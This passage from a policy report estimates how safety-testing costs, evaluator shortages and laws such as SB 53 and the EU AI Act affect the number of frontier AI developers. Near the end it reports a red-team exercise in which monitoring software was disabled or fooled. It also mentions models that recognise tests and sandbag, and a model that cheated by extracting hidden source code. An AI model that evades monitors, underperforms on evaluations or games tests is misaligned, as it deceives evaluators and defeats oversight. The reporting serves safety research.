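Cost explains the other companies' testing poorly. xAI's infrastructure cost about $1 billion a month, according to the same article, so the middle budget would equal less than four hours of that spending. Meta could afford the two kinds of test it didn't mention. Alibaba's cloud business sells about $5.2 billion of AI products a year, more than ten times DeepSeek's revenue, yet Alibaba disclosed no more testing than DeepSeek did.

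Cost also doesn't explain why a company would skip public benchmarks, which are cheap to run. A company short of money would probably run those and skip the uplift trials and audits. xAI's choice of mostly public tests somewhat fits this pattern, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclosed no dangerous-capability tests, not even cheap ones.

The shortage of experts might better explain why the expensive tests are missing, because a company can have money and still fail to find a team that knows how to assess a virology task. Companies may also test less when no law or important customer requires it, or because they believe their model is too far behind the leaders to add any danger. That belief can be reasonable, but a company still has to check it, at least with a quick comparison of benchmark scores.

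Some companies may also test more than they disclose. Z.ai stated that it had run its final safety evaluations on the version it released, but it doesn't mention tests in any of the four areas in its documents. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has tested privately or not tested at all.

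## How many developers can the market support once the bill is added?

A testing bill of $20 million a year would almost never change the number of companies at the frontier. In a standard economic model with five frontier companies, the added cost would have to reach about $1.7 billion per company before one left. Behind the frontier, where companies earn far less, a bill of around $40 million could be enough to make one leave.

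### The free-entry model

Economists estimate how many firms a market can support by comparing what each firm would earn to its fixed cost. Firms keep entering until one more would lose money. Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, reviewed such models and found that the largest sustainable number of firms depends on economies of scale, the size of the market and how hard firms compete on price.

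In a simple version, known as Cournot competition, identical firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to sell, and the price falls as the total rises. Suppose the price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total sold, and each unit costs *c* to supply. For an AI company, a unit could be a million tokens and *c* the cost of running the model to produce them. *F* is what a firm spends each year however much it sells. The number of firms, *n*, follows in four steps:

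1. A firm that sells *q* units earns (*a* − *bQ* − *c*)*q* before fixed costs. Taking its rivals' sales as given, it earns most when *bq* = *a* − *bQ* − *c*.
2. With *n* identical firms, *Q* = *nq*, so each sells *q* = (*a* − *c*) / *b*(*n* + 1).
3. Each firm's profit before fixed costs is therefore *bq*², or *S*/(*n* + 1)², where *S* stands for (*a* − *c*)²/*b*.
4. Entry stops when this profit equals the fixed cost. Setting *S*/(*n* + 1)² = *F* gives *n* = √(*S*/*F*) − 1.

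If the answer isn't a whole number, it has to be rounded down, since a fraction of a firm can't enter.

*S* measures the market's potential surplus, not its revenue. If everyone could buy at the running cost *c*, customers' total gain would be *S*/2. A monopolist would earn *S*/4 before fixed costs. Two markets with the same *S* can have very different revenues, because revenue also has to cover the cost of running the models.

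Most testing costs belong in *F* because they don't depend on how many customers use a model, though a developer pays some of them again with every model. The cost of monitoring for misuse grows with use, so part of it belongs in *c*. Because of the square root, a 1% rise in *F* lowers *n* + 1 by only about 0.5%.

### Five firms at the frontier

If *S* is $422.5 billion and *F* is $10 billion a year, then *S*/*F* is 42.25, its square root is 6.5, and *n* is 5.5, so five firms enter. Both dollar figures are invented, though $10 billion is about a quarter of Anthropic's annual rate of spending on computing in late 2026.

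| Firms in the market | Each firm's profit before fixed costs | After fixed costs of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $26.4 billion | $16.4 billion |
| 4 | $16.9 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 5 | $11.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 6 | $8.6 billion | −$1.4 billion |

Together the five firms earn $58.7 billion a year before fixed costs. The market's annual revenue is then about $117 billion if running the models costs half of revenue, or about $235 billion if it costs three quarters, with the same *S* and the same five firms in both cases.

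Adding $20 million of testing to each firm's yearly costs raises *F* to $10.02 billion and lowers *n* from 5.5 to about 5.49, so the market still supports five firms. The fifth leaves only when the added cost passes about $1.7 billion per firm, which is 42 times the high testing budget of $40.9 million in the previous section.

That $1.7 billion cushion is partly luck. The textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance* explains that free entry guarantees only that *n* firms can cover their fixed costs and that one more could not. With *S* at $422.5 billion, five firms would enter for any *F* between $8.6 billion and $11.7 billion, so the fifth firm's cushion could be anywhere from zero to $3.1 billion. If it were zero, any new cost would drive the firm out. If every value of *F* in that range is equally likely, $20 million of testing has about a 0.6% chance of driving out the fifth firm,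 and $40.9 million has about a 1.3% chance.

If the firm did leave, each remaining firm would earn $5.2 billion more before fixed costs, which helps explain why critics suspect large firms of seeking rules that shut out rivals.

In this model, losing a firm can even increase the total gain to customers and firms, which is highest with three firms. The fourth and fifth take most of their sales from the others, yet each spends another $10 billion developing the same product. Polo calls this business stealing and finds that it leads to too much entry when products are identical. However, the calculation leaves out innovation and the value of having a choice of AI models.

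The figure of five depends heavily on how the firms compete. *The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008) describes two other cases. If firms with identical products compete directly on price, the market can hold only one, because two would push the price down to the running cost and neither could recover its fixed cost. In the other case, firms still choose quantities but customers spend the same total whatever the price, and the number of firms is √(*S*/*F*), where *S* now means total spending. With spending of $117 billion and fixed costs of $10 billion, the formula gives 3.4, so three firms enter instead of five. Adding $20 million of testing to the fixed costs lowers that result by less than 0.01. The model is therefore reasonable for judging whether a small added cost would change the number of developers, though it is poor at predicting the number itself.

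It also assumes that firms need to make a profit. Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that frontier companies were losing a lot of money, probably because they were investing heavily in research and growth. Investors who accept losses of billions in the hope of later profits are unlikely to pull out because of another $40 million a year.

### Counting delay as a cost

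Delay can matter more than the tests themselves. In the earlier example of a leading company, releasing a model four weeks late cost $200 million in revenue, so four such delays in a year would cost $800 million. Counting all of that as a fixed cost lowers *n* from 5.5 to 5.25, so the market still supports five firms. The total delay would have to reach about 35 weeks a year, or nearly nine weeks for each of four releases, to use up the fifth firm's $1.7 billion.

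If the fifth firm's cushion is equally likely to be anything from zero to $3.1 billion, though, an extra $800 million has about a 26% chance of driving it out of the market. That is 20 times the chance that the high testing budget would drive it out.

The 26% is probably too high if every developer has to wait. Some of the revenue that a late developer loses goes to rivals, and much of that loss disappears if all developers release four weeks late. The market would still shrink somewhat, because customers would spend those weeks with older models. A 1% fall in *S* would lower *n* only to 5.47.

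The same four weeks of testing can cost a developer more under voluntary rules than under compulsory ones, because its rivals can choose not to wait.

### Smaller developers near the frontier

The same calculation gives a less comfortable result for companies behind the leaders. If they form a market of their own, in which each spends $1 billion over three years, or $333 million a year, and *S* is $24 billion, then *n* is 7.49, so seven firms enter. Each earns $375 million before fixed costs and $42 million after.

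| Yearly testing cost per firm | *n* | Firms that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.49 | 7 |
| $1.2 million (low budget) | 7.47 | 7 |
| $5.1 million (middle budget) | 7.42 | 7 |
| $40.9 million (high budget) | 7.01 | 7 |
| $78 million (high budget, with staff paid $1 million a year) | 6.64 | 6 |

The high budget leaves the seventh firm with less than $1 million of profit. Seven firms would enter this market for any *F* between $296 million and $375 million. If all those values are equally likely, the middle budget has a 6% chance of driving out a firm and the high budget has a 52% chance.

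Delay adds little here. A four-week delay would cost a company of DeepSeek's size an estimated $3.5 million, so two a year would cost $7 million. Together with the middle budget, they lower *n* to 7.34.

Most companies in this group could use the low or middle budget. Their number could fall if every developer had to run the leaders' full programme, regardless of what its models can do.

Unlike the seven identical developers assumed here, real companies differ in profit, and the least profitable one leaves the market first. A developer that makes $3 million a year in profit can't cover a $5.1 million bill from that profit, even if the bill is only 1.5% of its spending. It would have to raise prices, find an investor willing to fund its losses, or test less.

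### When firms raise their own costs

So far we have taken the entry cost *F* as given, like the cost of building a factory. John Sutton's *Market Structure* (2007) reviews fifteen years of research on why some industries are more concentrated than others. According to Sheldon, Sutton's central argument is that firms often choose how large their fixed costs will be.

When the cost of entry is the price of a factory, a larger market supports more firms. But if customers will switch to whichever product is better, a larger market makes it worthwhile to spend more on research or advertising, and rivals have to match that spending or lose their customers. Fixed costs then rise along with the market, so growth no longer makes room for newcomers.

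Suppose the frontier market in the example doubles, so that *S* is $845 billion. If *F* stays at $10 billion, *n* rises to 8.2 and three more firms enter, but if competition on quality pushes *F* up to $20 billion, *n* stays at 5.5. In general, if *F* is always a share *f* of *S*, then *n* = √(1/*f*) − 1, which does not depend on the size of the market.

Evidence from older industries supports the argument. Researchers have found that minimum concentration is higher in industries where firms compete through advertising or research. In supermarkets, concentration stayed well above zero however large the market was.

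Frontier AI looks much more like this than like an industry with a fixed price of entry. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects*, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra report that developers increased the computing power used in frontier models by a factor of 4.1 a year over 15 years. They expected that growth to continue for at least another three to five years. Chips got cheaper over that time, so spending grew more slowly than computing power, but still quickly.

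If the cost of testing stays at $20 million while *F* grows from $10 billion to $40 billion, testing falls from 0.2% to 0.05% of fixed costs. Subsidising the tests would do little to bring in new developers, because a company that can't match the leaders' spending on computing still couldn't after saving 0.05% of its fixed costs.

Sutton's argument could also apply to testing if customers began to choose models for their safety records. A bank might prefer a developer with a moderate-assurance audit to one with a limited audit, and the second developer would then have to buy the better audit too. Testing budgets would grow with the market, as training budgets have, but there is little sign of this so far.

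Sheldon applies the theory to genetically modified crops, an industry with heavy research spending and safety approvals. Six firms ran over 80% of American field trials from 1998. He expects strict approval rules to reduce competition in two ways. Large firms start with more experience dealing with regulators, an advantage that fades as others learn. Approval also raises fixed costs, which keeps the number of firms lower for as long as the rules last.

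He doesn't measure either effect, and the industry had other reasons to concentrate. American biotechnology companies spent 71.4% of their sales on research in 1996–2000, compared with 10.5% for drug companies, and seed firms merged rapidly. Few firms remained, but it is hard to say how many left because of safety approval.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

If the market is heading towards a single developer anyway, the cost of testing hardly affects the outcome. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it at a lower total cost than two could. If each firm pays a fixed cost *F* and a running cost *c* per unit, one firm can supply *Q* units for *F* + *cQ*, while two firms together would need 2*F* + *cQ*, so one firm is always cheaper.

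The market above is a natural monopoly by that definition even though it holds five firms. The definition describes which arrangement would be cheapest, but the number of firms that survive depends on how large *F* is relative to the profits available and how hard the firms compete on price.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive but answering each additional question costs little, so the average cost falls as a company gains customers. One company can also make several models more cheaply than several companies could, and newcomers have trouble getting enough talent, data and computing power. They expect intense competition among models behind the frontier.

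In a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the same two economists found fierce competition among the leading companies but still thought economies of scale might concentrate the market. They worried about tipping, in which a small lead grows until one company has nearly all the customers.

Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly. They argue that a fixed cost should be judged against the size of the market, and that training is cheap by this standard. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and outsiders guessed that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. OpenAI was expected to take in more than $13 billion in 2025 and to spend perhaps $5 billion on running its models. That would leave about $8 billion to cover a training run of $1 billion.

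This comparison makes entry look cheaper than it is because it counts one successful training run instead of the whole project. If even a quarter of Anthropic's computing budget in late 2026 went to development, the fixed cost would be around $10 billion a year, ten times the guess for GPT-5. The market has also grown very quickly, so the paper's main point still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

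Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that companies can follow close behind the leaders for much less money. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability has been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. Each further step in ability also takes many times more computing, so a company can save most of the cost by accepting a slightly weaker model. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, which performed far better than GPT-4 had a year or so earlier, at a small fraction of GPT-4's reported training cost.

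They also doubt that a large user base protects a leading developer from competitors. Social networks become more valuable as more people join, and earlier analyses, such as Vipra and Korinek's, expected a similar effect in AI because users generate training data. But developers now improve their models mainly by training them on problems with checkable answers, which requires well-designed problems more than users' conversations. Customers' preferences also differ, and someone who prefers Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics may pay for both.

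The industry's history so far supports their view. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and had more money and computing power than any newcomer. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it, though with money from large technology companies.

He, Yang and Zhao (2026) reach a less reassuring result in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*. In their model, a developer with a slightly better product can set a price that leaves its rivals with no profitable sales. If a task costs $2 to complete with either of two AI systems, and customers value the better result at $1 more, the leader can charge just under $3. Its rival could then win customers only by charging less than its $2 cost, so it sells nothing.

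That conclusion holds only if customers agree on which model is better and the leader stays ahead. If a third of customers prefer the rival's style or how it handles their work, the rival keeps them. With open-weight models as close behind as they were in late 2026, a leader that drove out its rivals would have only about three months before customers could get similar ability elsewhere.

Goldstein and Salib count roughly four companies at the front, and Vipra and Korinek expected only a few producers there, with many more competing behind. The industry also looked that way in late 2026. The two pairs disagree, however, about whether a lead brings lasting power over prices, and so about what governments should do. Vipra and Korinek think the leading developers may need to be regulated like public utilities, including through safety standards. Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone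 for now, because they think a few competing leaders with temporary profits have strong reasons to innovate.

Close followers keep profit margins thin, which makes it harder for developers to pay for testing. In one future that Goldstein and Salib sketch, AI companies make a profit of about 1% of revenue, like American grocery stores. A developer with revenue of $450 million, about the size of DeepSeek, would then make $4.5 million a year, less than the middle testing budget of $5.1 million. It could cover that bill by raising prices about 1.1% if all its competitors had to pay the same amount, but it would have trouble raising prices at all if some of them could avoid testing.

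### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce on 25 May 2018, limits how companies use personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied how it affected the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor counts. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

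One week after enforcement began, the average site had cut its suppliers by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the largest suppliers. When a site that had used Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of the two, it kept Google 98.9% of the time.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The index for suppliers rose 17%, from 146 to 171, which is equivalent to a market of 68 equal-sized firms shrinking to 58. Among advertising suppliers, it rose 25%.

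But by the end of 2018 the average number of suppliers and the overall index had returned to about where they started. Advertising was the exception, with 6.3% fewer suppliers per site and a market 6.3% more concentrated than before. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose and most suppliers lost market share. Sites cut suppliers even when their audience was outside Europe and the law didn't apply to them.

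The immediate drop is the more reliable result. Three quarters of it happened within days of the deadline, and no other event explains it well. The recovery is harder to interpret, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and Johnson and colleagues had no comparable group unaffected by the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have concluded that they could resume their earlier practices.

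For AI, the comparison is most useful as a warning about how customers might behave. In the study, websites dropped small suppliers, perhaps because a large supplier seemed better or legally safer. The study didn't find that small suppliers went out of business because they couldn't afford to comply. A hospital choosing an AI model might similarly prefer a famous developer with a long safety report, and a small developer could lose that sale even after paying for every required test. A trusted certificate might help the small developer by giving the hospital some reason to believe its test results.

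The size of the effect doesn't carry over to frontier AI. A website can drop one of its 14 suppliers in an afternoon and add it back a month later, whereas a company may build its software around one or two AI models. The frontier AI market also starts far more concentrated. Five equal developers would score 2,000 on the index, and losing one would raise the score to 2,500, a larger increase than the GDPR caused.

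### Audit costs under Sarbanes-Oxley

The closest precedent for compulsory audits is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(b) of the act requires an outside auditor to check a company's controls over its financial reporting. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares never had to comply, because regulators kept postponing their deadline until Congress exempted them in 2010.

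In 2006 GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that smaller companies faced disproportionately high audit costs. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces GAO's figures by company size, and Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* explains that they are median audit fees relative to revenue.

| Company's market value | Median audit fees per $100 of revenue |
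|---|---|
| $75 million or less | $1.14 |
| $75 million to $250 million | $0.56 |
| $250 million to $500 million | $0.40 |
| $500 million to $700 million | $0.30 |
| $700 million to $1 billion | $0.25 |
| More than $1 billion | $0.13 |

AI testing also takes a larger share of revenue from smaller developers, as in the table. The middle budget is 1.0% to 1.3% of DeepSeek's revenue, close to what the smallest companies in the table paid. The high budget is about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, roughly half the share that the largest companies paid.

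The fees in the table cover the whole financial audit, much of which companies would have bought without the act. To isolate the extra cost, GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined companies that grew too large for their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost the exemption, and then roughly levelled off. The sample included only 98 companies, and GAO warns that it doesn't represent all American firms.

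The companies' own work adds to the cost. In a survey that GAO cites, companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year on compliance, while those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. A company with many times the revenue therefore spent less than twice as much.

Audits also got cheaper with practice. One study that GAO reviewed found that fees rose by more than 50% for companies that first came under the requirement between 2004 and 2007, compared with 13% in recent years. In the meantime, regulators dropped procedures they considered unnecessary. AI audits could also get cheaper, although AI systems keep gaining new abilities that auditors need to check, while the basic rules of accounting change slowly.

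Whether these costs reduced the number of public companies is a separate question. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) estimated the cost of regulation from how companies avoided it. If a rule applies at $75 million of publicly held shares, and unusually many companies stay just below that amount, the rule must be expensive enough to be worth avoiding. The paper found such clusters at three regulatory thresholds, and none in years when the thresholds didn't exist.

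They then used the estimated costs to study 21,066 private companies backed by venture capital. After 2000, such a company had a 0.95% chance of going public in a given year. Without Sarbanes-Oxley, the chance would have been only slightly higher, at 0.96%, mainly because many of the companies were small enough to be exempt. Without any of the regulatory costs they estimated, it would have been 1.4%.

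Ewens and colleagues conclude that regulation explains only 7.4% of the fall in the chance of going public since before 2000 (a Columbia Business School summary gives 7.3%). But regulation may still have a considerable effect today. By their estimates, a company's chance of going public is 0.95% with regulatory costs and 1.4% without them, so the costs may have discouraged about a third of the companies that would otherwise have gone public.

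Dharmapala is more sceptical that the burden was large. He also found companies clustering below the $75 million line, but not many, and almost none from 2010 to 2015. If avoiding the audit had still been worth a great deal, more companies would presumably have kept the value of their shares below the line. The evidence isn't conclusive, because staying small has disadvantages that nobody can observe.

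Going public is also much easier to give up than frontier AI. A company that avoids the stock market can keep its business and raise money privately, but a developer that stops training frontier models gives up its main business, so it would probably accept a higher bill before doing so. For that reason, the Sarbanes-Oxley studies are likely to overstate how many developers would leave.

They could also understate it because the United States already had a large accounting profession in 2002, so a company willing to pay the fee could find an auditor. A frontier developer with $1 million to spend may not find a qualified team that is available.

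## How many developers can the available evaluators examine?

Two hundred full-time evaluators could test every major release from about 15 developers if one outside body examined each release, or from about five developers if three did. Two hundred is a guess, but plausible for late 2026. A shortage of evaluators doesn't directly limit the number of developers, because a company can usually release a model that no outsider has tested.

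### Staff and budgets

The largest evaluator with a public headcount is Britain's AI Security Institute, which says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million (about $88 million) a year. Some of the staff research alignment, persuasion or how society can adapt to AI, so fewer than 100 are free to test new models. METR has 35 staff.

The American government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), gets $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). At the $288,000 per employee assumed in the earlier budgets, $10 million would pay for about 35 people and leave nothing for computing.

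CAISSI has also lost staff, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a news report that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A bill that a House committee advanced in June would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

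### Hiring at $500,000 a year

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR can raise the money it needs but that a lack of people holds it back. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, gives METR's top advertised salary as $503,000. The roughly $71 million that donors committed in the six months to August would pay that salary for a year to 141 people, four times as many as METR employs.

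METR can still hire, but not as many people as it wants. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes strong interest from candidates and several good hires, including researchers from top PhD programmes. Barnes would like a team many times larger.

More money might also help more than her remark suggests. METR's president, Chris Painter, said its salaries are close to those at AI companies but it can't offer shares. If matching a company's full pay package took $2 million a year per person, 35 people would cost $70 million a year, almost everything METR raised in those six months. An evaluator with that budget could hire engineers who now build models. Hiring from a developer's safety team would add less, since those people already do similar work.

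AISI pays far less, up to £145,000 (about $195,000) for staff other than senior leaders, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some skilled people will therefore accept much lower pay to do this work, but an institute can't plan on finding hundreds more.

Demand is also growing. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. Six of METR's 35 staff (17%) work inside Anthropic. METR could supply five teams of that size, with five people left for everything else.

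Painter expects the field to grow very quickly once the industry agrees on norms or governments set clear rules, partly because more company employees would then be willing to join. METR would benefit from such rules, but the argument is reasonable because few people will train for a profession that might not exist in three years.

### Days instead of weeks

Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. The shared, capped connections described earlier limit how much they can do in that time.

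GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours. Suppose a tester can run only one attempt at a time, and each has a 5% chance of success.

| Time available | Attempts completed | Chance of seeing at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 7 | 30% |
| 3 weeks | 32 | 81% |
| 38 days | 59 | 95% |

All 59 attempts would cost less than $10,000 at $168 each. The tester in this example has enough money and staff. Running ten attempts at once would cut the 38 days to about four, but only the developer can permit that.

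Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited access because they depend on the companies' goodwill. Governments are in a similar position. AISI has no regulatory power, and The New York Times reports that its researchers aren't told how the leading models are trained.

Apollo Research favours testing models during training, which would give evaluators more time. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, also wants this because, even before release, a model with bad aims could do harm inside the company building it.

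### Four developers in one report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, gives some idea of how much a small organisation can cover. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. It also collected private information about how the companies use and monitor AI agents.

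One researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not hide a large operation from an active investigation.

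Suppose half of METR's 35 staff worked on the report for the 15 weeks from early February to its publication. That would be about 260 person-weeks, or 65 per company. The real number could easily be half or double that.

The report didn't cover SpaceXAI, one of the five leading companies, or any Chinese developer. METR has also piloted a risk assessment with Amazon, which brings its total to five developers. The gaps may not be due to a lack of staff, since METR can study internal models only at companies that give it access.

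### The capacity formula

The number of developers that evaluators can cover depends on how much time they have and how much each developer needs:

developers covered = evaluator weeks available ÷ (releases per developer × evaluator weeks per release)

This example assumes 200 evaluators who each spend 40 weeks a year on testing. They could be METR's 35 staff, 100 people at AISI and 65 elsewhere. It also assumes that each developer makes eight releases a year, counting smaller models and major updates, and that testing each release takes 64 person-weeks, such as eight people working for eight weeks.

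1. The evaluators have 200 × 40 = 8,000 weeks a year.
2. Each developer needs 8 × 64 = 512 weeks a year.
3. The evaluators can cover 8,000 ÷ 512 = 15.6 developers, or 15 in full.
4. If three separate bodies each do a full examination of every release, a developer needs 1,536 weeks, and the evaluators can cover only five.

Fifteen would be enough for the dozen or so developers within a year of the frontier, but five would cover only the companies at the frontier itself.

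The answer changes a great deal with the depth of the examination:

| Work per release | Developers covered by one body per release | By three bodies per release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 person-weeks (eight people for one week) | 125 | 41 |
| 64 person-weeks (eight people for eight weeks) | 15 | 5 |
| 96 person-weeks (as much as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, if its team works full time) | 10 | 3 |

The figure of 200 is probably too high, because it includes managers, support staff and people who mainly do research. If only half of these 200 people's time goes to testing releases, the middle row falls to seven developers with one body and two developers with three bodies.

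Evaluators' staff also can't always replace one another. Suppose every release needs eight weeks of a virologist's time, and only ten suitable virologists are available. If they can work 400 weeks a year between them, they can cover 50 releases, or six developers, however many programmers the evaluators employ. Hiring therefore raises capacity only if the new staff have the scarcest skill.

Examining companies periodically would let the same workforce cover more of them. METR considers this a much more promising way to assess misalignment than studying one model at the time of its release. If each developer were examined twice a year, at 64 person-weeks per round, 200 evaluators could cover 62 developers, or 20 if three bodies each examined every developer. But a review every six months can't show whether the safeguards work on a model released between reviews, so some testing of individual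 releases would have to continue.

### Can AI do the evaluators' work?

Software already does much of the repetitive work in evaluations. AISI's red team uses an algorithm that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts. METR has released Hawk, its system for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it.

If AI took over 60% of the work on each release, the 64 person-weeks would fall to about 26, and the 200 evaluators could cover 39 developers instead of 15. Faster AI wouldn't raise coverage any further unless it also took over some of the remaining 40%.

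Much of that remainder calls for judgement, which current models are worse at. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work that matters for speeding up AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

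Philosophy is only a rough stand-in for safety research, but there is also no answer key for judging whether an experiment shows that a model is safe. Training on checkable answers has improved models at coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to judgement. Models may still get better at judgement soon, so the November result is a poor guide to what evaluators will be able to delegate to them in a year or two.

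A problem that is harder to fix is that models can recognise tests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Barnes described a model that notices it is in a dangerous-capability evaluation and deliberately does a mediocre job. She didn't think this was very likely, but said a weak model and a dangerous one hiding its abilities would get the same score. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, warns that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse.

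Automation does little to solve this, because it mainly makes repeating a test cheaper. In the earlier example, 59 attempts gave a 95% chance of seeing a rare ability only because the attempts were independent. If a model detects the test and withholds the ability, it will do so on every attempt, so running more of them won't reveal it.

Models also cheat to get higher scores. GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly cheated on difficult tasks when METR tested it in June, for instance by extracting hidden source code to find the answer. Other AI models can search the test records for cheating, but a person still has to decide whether a suspicious step was cheating and check whether the search missed anything.

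Meanwhile, each release may need more work. METR found earlier that the length of tasks models can complete had doubled about every seven months over six years, and about every four months more recently. At those rates, the tasks become three to eight times as long in a year. Even a threefold increase in the work per release would cancel the gain from automating 60% of it.

### What happens when evaluators run out of time

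The easiest response is to test less thoroughly. If 12 developers each make eight releases a year, 200 evaluators can spend 83 person-weeks on each release. If three bodies share that time, each gets 28 person-weeks instead of the 64 it wanted. With 24 developers, each body would get 14. Outside evaluators would still have tested every model, and a customer might not notice that the tests had become shallower.

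Evaluators could instead keep their standards and make developers wait. Waiting times rise steeply as a team approaches full capacity. If requests arrive at random and a specialist team needs two weeks on average for each, the average wait under a standard formula is 2 × *u*/(1 − *u*) weeks, where *u* is the share of time the team is busy. The wait is two weeks when the team is busy half the time, eight weeks at 80% and 18 weeks at 90%. Booking tests in advance or sharing work between teams would shorten the wait.

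Few developers would wait that long voluntarily. A leading company that lost $50 million in revenue for each week of delay would lose $400 million over eight weeks. It could instead release the model after only its own tests, and the evaluators might examine it later or never. Evaluators would probably test the most capable models first, so developers of less capable models would be the most likely to go without outside testing.

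金融界 raises the possibility that developers will have to release models more slowly if there aren't enough people to test them. That would ease the shortage without reducing the number of developers. At four releases a year instead of eight, the 200 evaluators could cover 31 developers, or ten if three bodies tested each release.

The number of developers could fall only if the law forbids them to release a model before an outsider has tested it. Four releases a year, each with an eight-week wait, would add up to 32 weeks of delay. In the earlier market example, about 35 weeks of delay was enough to push out the fifth frontier company, though the loss would be smaller if its rivals had to wait just as long. A government could prevent this by training more evaluators before the rule took effect, or by accepting a shorter test.

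## Can the rules be written so that smaller developers can afford them?

The rules can largely be written so that smaller developers can afford them. The American state laws passed so far place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a company of that size can pay for an audit. But revenue and computing power are poor guides to how dangerous a model is, so an exemption meant to spare small companies the cost can also leave a dangerous model untested.

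### Who has to buy what

The details for California, New York and the EU in this table come from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff. Nobody publishes a list of the companies above each threshold, so the counts are estimates based on the dozen or so developers within a year of the frontier.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do or buy | Companies, roughly |
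|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations on a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Publish a safety framework and follow it; summarise the risks of internal use every three months | 5 to 10 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same companies | Publish a more detailed framework; report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days | 5 to 10 |
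| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Commission an independent audit every year from January 2028 | 5 to 10 |
| The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers that have used at least 10²⁵ operations on a model deployed in the EU, whatever their revenue | Under the Code, have outsiders evaluate each new model, with some exceptions | A dozen or more |

California's law costs developers little because it doesn't require an outside audit. However, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a cautious lawyer may advise the company to promise less in it. Illinois also requires developers to pay for an outside audit.

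The EU's rules apply to the smallest companies. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, there is no minimum revenue, and a company below the frontier is exempt from the safety requirements only if the European AI Office grants a waiver. Following the EU's Code of Practice is one way to comply. Meta has declined to sign it, so it has to show by other means that it meets the law.

The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. If the release has to wait, those four weeks would cost a company of DeepSeek's size about $3.5 million and a leading company $200 million in revenue, based on the earlier examples. Developers can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. This exception suits developers behind the frontier, provided they know enough about the older model to make the comparison.

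### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

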